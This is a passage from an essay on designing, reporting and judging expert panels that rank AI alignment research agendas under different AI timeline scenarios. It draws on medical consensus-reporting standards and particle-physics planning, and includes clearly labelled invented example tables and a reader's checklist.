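Medical researchers have standards for reporting this kind of exercise. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, list 35 things that a published consensus study should include. They drew on a review which found that studies often fail to explain how organisers chose the panel, what counted as consensus or how many people answered each round. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* has 31 items, some of which cover post-publication steps such as evaluation and implementation.

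Gattrell and colleagues wrote ACCORD for health research, though *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* suggests that it may also be useful in related fields such as the social sciences. None of its 35 items concerns scenarios. An alignment panel would need to publish at least the following:

- the full text of each scenario, with the probabilities that panellists gave to different readings of it
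- the exact question, the rating scale and any background material that panellists saw
- how the organisers chose the panel, how many people rated each agenda, and what interests and expected timelines they had
- the ratings before and after discussion
- the aggregation rule, with a dated public record showing that the organisers chose it before they saw any answers
- the tiers, with an interval for each agenda's rank
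- dissents, with the reasons for them
- anonymised data and the code that produces the orderings
- who paid for the exercise, and what influence they had on it

The organisers may have good reasons to depart from their plan, but they need to publish those reasons too. ACCORD's own Delphi panel, for example, didn't reach stable agreement on an item about the role of patients and the public. Support was 87.5% in the first round but 76% in the third, below the required 80%. The steering committee restored the item anyway, and published the votes and its reasons. A reader who disagrees with the committee can ignore that item.

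HEPAP was similarly open about its members' interests. *HEPAP meeting, including guidelines for the P5 presentation, discussion, and vote* (Seidel, 2023) names four employees of national laboratories who could not vote on P5's plan, and lists restrictions on what other members could discuss. Within P5, members with a conflict of interest could state facts but not give opinions. A panel that answers anonymously can't list its members' interests by name, but it can report how many of an agenda's raters work on that agenda and how the ordering changes when their ratings are left out.

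The funder's interests also matter. Noetel's Delphi study of AI risks received money from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and its panel judged finance to be among the sectors most vulnerable to AI. The paper discloses that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data or their interpretation. Without that disclosure, readers might reasonably wonder whether the bank had influenced the finding.

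### Recording dissent

P5 made all its decisions by consensus and HEPAP voted on the plan as a whole, so there is no record of how many members would have chosen differently. Lacking such a record would be a serious loss for alignment, where a minority may turn out to be right about a scenario that the majority understood poorly.

A useful record of dissent gives the scenario, the number of dissenters, their reason and the evidence that would change their minds. Here is an invented example: "For the short timeline, 11 of the 45 people who rated interpretability put it first, because they expect simple probes for deception to be ready in time. They would change their minds if the probes failed on models trained to evade them."

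The organisers should decide in advance which dissents to print, perhaps any that at least three panellists share. Otherwise, they could leave out the ones they find embarrassing. The dissenters should also approve the wording, since people who disagree with an argument often summarise it badly.

### A model table

These results come from an invented panel of 48. Each cell gives the tier, the interval for the agenda's rank, and the mean rating before and after discussion.

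| Agenda (number of raters) | If AI can do all AI research by the end of 2030 | If it can't do so before 2045 | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (46) | Tier 1, rank 1–2 (7.4, then 7.6) | Tier 3, rank 4 (4.1, then 4.0) | Short timeline: 6 expect companies to pay for this work anyway |
| Scalable oversight (44) | Tier 1, rank 1–2 (6.3, then 7.1) | Tier 2, rank 2–3 (6.1, then 6.2) | Long timeline: 5 expect today's methods to be obsolete |
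| Interpretability (45) | Tier 2, rank 3 (4.6, then 4.4) | Tier 1, rank 1 (8.0, then 8.3) | Short timeline: 11 expect probes for deception to be ready |
| Agent foundations (21) | Tier 3, rank 4 (2.2, then 2.3) | Tier 2, rank 2–3 (6.7, then 6.6) | Short timeline: 3 expect AI systems to finish the theory |

Oversight's short-timeline rating changed the most, rising by 0.8 during discussion. Readers can check the rationales to see whether someone offered new evidence or the panel just moved towards a popular view. Agent foundations has fewer than half as many raters as the other agendas, so its position depends more on who felt able to judge it.

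The table has no column for an overall rank, because that would require a probability for each scenario. It also omits the futures between 2030 and 2045, so the two columns don't cover every possibility.

### How readers and funders can misuse a ranking

Readers, even researchers who know the work well, may quote one scenario's ordering as the panel's general opinion. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI risks that large companies acknowledge with the results of Noetel's Delphi study, which several of its authors had helped to run. Its abstract includes competitive dynamics among the risks that experts judged most severe, but doesn't mention that this was in the business-as-usual scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts thought competitive dynamics were less likely than environmental harm to cause a catastrophe.

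The abstract could have stated the assumption in a few words. Peterson's brief news article on P5's plan, *US Particle Physics Leaders Agree on Priorities for Next Decade* (2023), still kept the two main budgets separate. Organisers can help by putting the assumption in the heading of every column and chart, since people often copy these without the surrounding text. They can also supply a sentence for journalists to quote, such as "The panel put evaluations and oversight first if AI arrives by 2030, but interpretability first if it takes until 2045."

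Several funders may read the same ranking and crowd into the same agenda. Suppose the first extra $10 million for evaluations would do 8 units of good and the second only 4, while the first extra $10 million for oversight would do 7. The panel would be correct to rank evaluations first, but only for the first $10 million. If two funders each gave $10 million to evaluations, they would achieve 12 units, compared with 15 if one of them funded oversight instead.

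The organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the spending level panellists assumed and asking what further funding would achieve for top-tier agendas. Funders can tell each other about large grants before they make them. They can also borrow P5's "R&D only" category, because a small grant that keeps three or four people working on a low-ranked agenda preserves knowledge that would take years to rebuild if another scenario came true.

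Removing names from the data may not be enough to keep panellists anonymous. If the file lists each person's country, type of employer and main agenda, those details may fit only one panellist, such as an independent researcher in Norway who works on agent foundations. A colleague could then look up how that person rated everyone else's work.

As a safeguard, the organisers can merge categories until every combination includes at least five people. They can also publish the rationales in a separate file, so that recognising someone's writing doesn't reveal their ratings. These changes prevent outsiders from checking some things, such as whether insiders favoured their own agendas, so the organisers need to check these themselves and publish the results.

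Noetel's study named many of its 272 experts. Doing the same is riskier with a panel of 48 alignment researchers, because a list of names makes it much easier to match a person to a row of data when the panel is small. Panellists should know this before they agree to be named.

### When a ranking expires

Noetel's panel finished in November 2025 and the paper came out in June 2026. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have doubled between the panel's last answers and publication. Organisers of an alignment panel should therefore print the fieldwork dates on every ordering. They could also release the main table within a few weeks and the full report later.

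The orderings also have to be published in time for the funder's budget decisions. Seidel and colleagues note that P5's report, which HEPAP approved in December 2023, was too late for the government's 2025 budget request.

Each ordering needs its own expiry date. Suppose a panel meets at the end of 2026 and assumes that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2030. An agenda that needs four years could just finish in time if it were funded immediately, but not if it were funded a year later. An ordering for that scenario might reasonably expire after 12 months, while one that assumes a 2045 takeover might last three years.

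Some events should trigger a new round sooner. P5 built a few triggers into its plan. For example, it recommended a new panel for the time when major decisions about a Higgs factory abroad were due, and said that a hint of dark matter in an experiment might justify a second detector. The right response for an alignment panel depends on what the event changes:

| Event | What it changes | Response |
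|---|---|---|
| Forecasters move their timelines forward by three years | The probability of each scenario | Update the weights and keep the ratings |
| Probes for deception fail on a new kind of model | The value of one agenda | Ask the panel to rate interpretability again in every scenario |
| Another funder doubles spending on evaluations | The value of extra money | Ask the panel to rate evaluations again in every scenario |
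| A government stops companies from training larger models | The conditions in the scenario texts | Rewrite the affected scenarios and run them again |
| The date in a scenario passes | Whether the scenario is still possible | Withdraw that ordering |

The organisers should write down the triggers for a new round before publication and name someone to check them every few months. Without a named person, a ranking can stay online for years after the people who made it have stopped believing it. A new round doesn't always need the whole panel. Fifteen or twenty of the original members could re-rate the agendas near the funder's cut-off, and the organisers could reconvene everyone only if an agenda's average rating moved by more than a point.

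### A checklist for judging a published ranking

Someone with only a few minutes should start with the first three questions, because a ranking that fails any of them is hard to interpret.

| Question | Fault that it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Does each ordering come with its full scenario text? | Panellists imagined different futures, or readers are applying the ordering to the wrong one |
| What exactly did the organisers ask? | A ranking of importance is passing for a ranking of where to give money |
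| How many people rated each agenda? | A high place rests on three or four opinions |
| Who was on the panel, and what did they stand to gain? | One camp, or the people who work on an agenda, decided its place |
| Did the organisers fix the aggregation rule before they saw the answers? | They chose the rule that favoured the result they wanted |
| How did the ratings change during discussion? | Panellists followed the majority without learning anything |
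| Did panellists answer the scenarios in different orders? | Anchoring made the orderings look more alike than the panel's opinions are |
| Do the ranks have intervals or tiers? | Chance differences look like real ones |
| Are there dissents, with numbers and reasons? | An average hides two opposed groups |
| If there is a combined list, whose probabilities does it use? | Someone's timeline forecast is hidden in the ranking |
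| What does each agenda need in every scenario? | An agenda looks robust only because no scenario tested its weak point |
| Can an outsider reproduce the orderings from the data? | The published list contains errors or breaks its own rules |
| When did the panel answer, and when does the ordering expire? | The ranking describes a field that has since changed |
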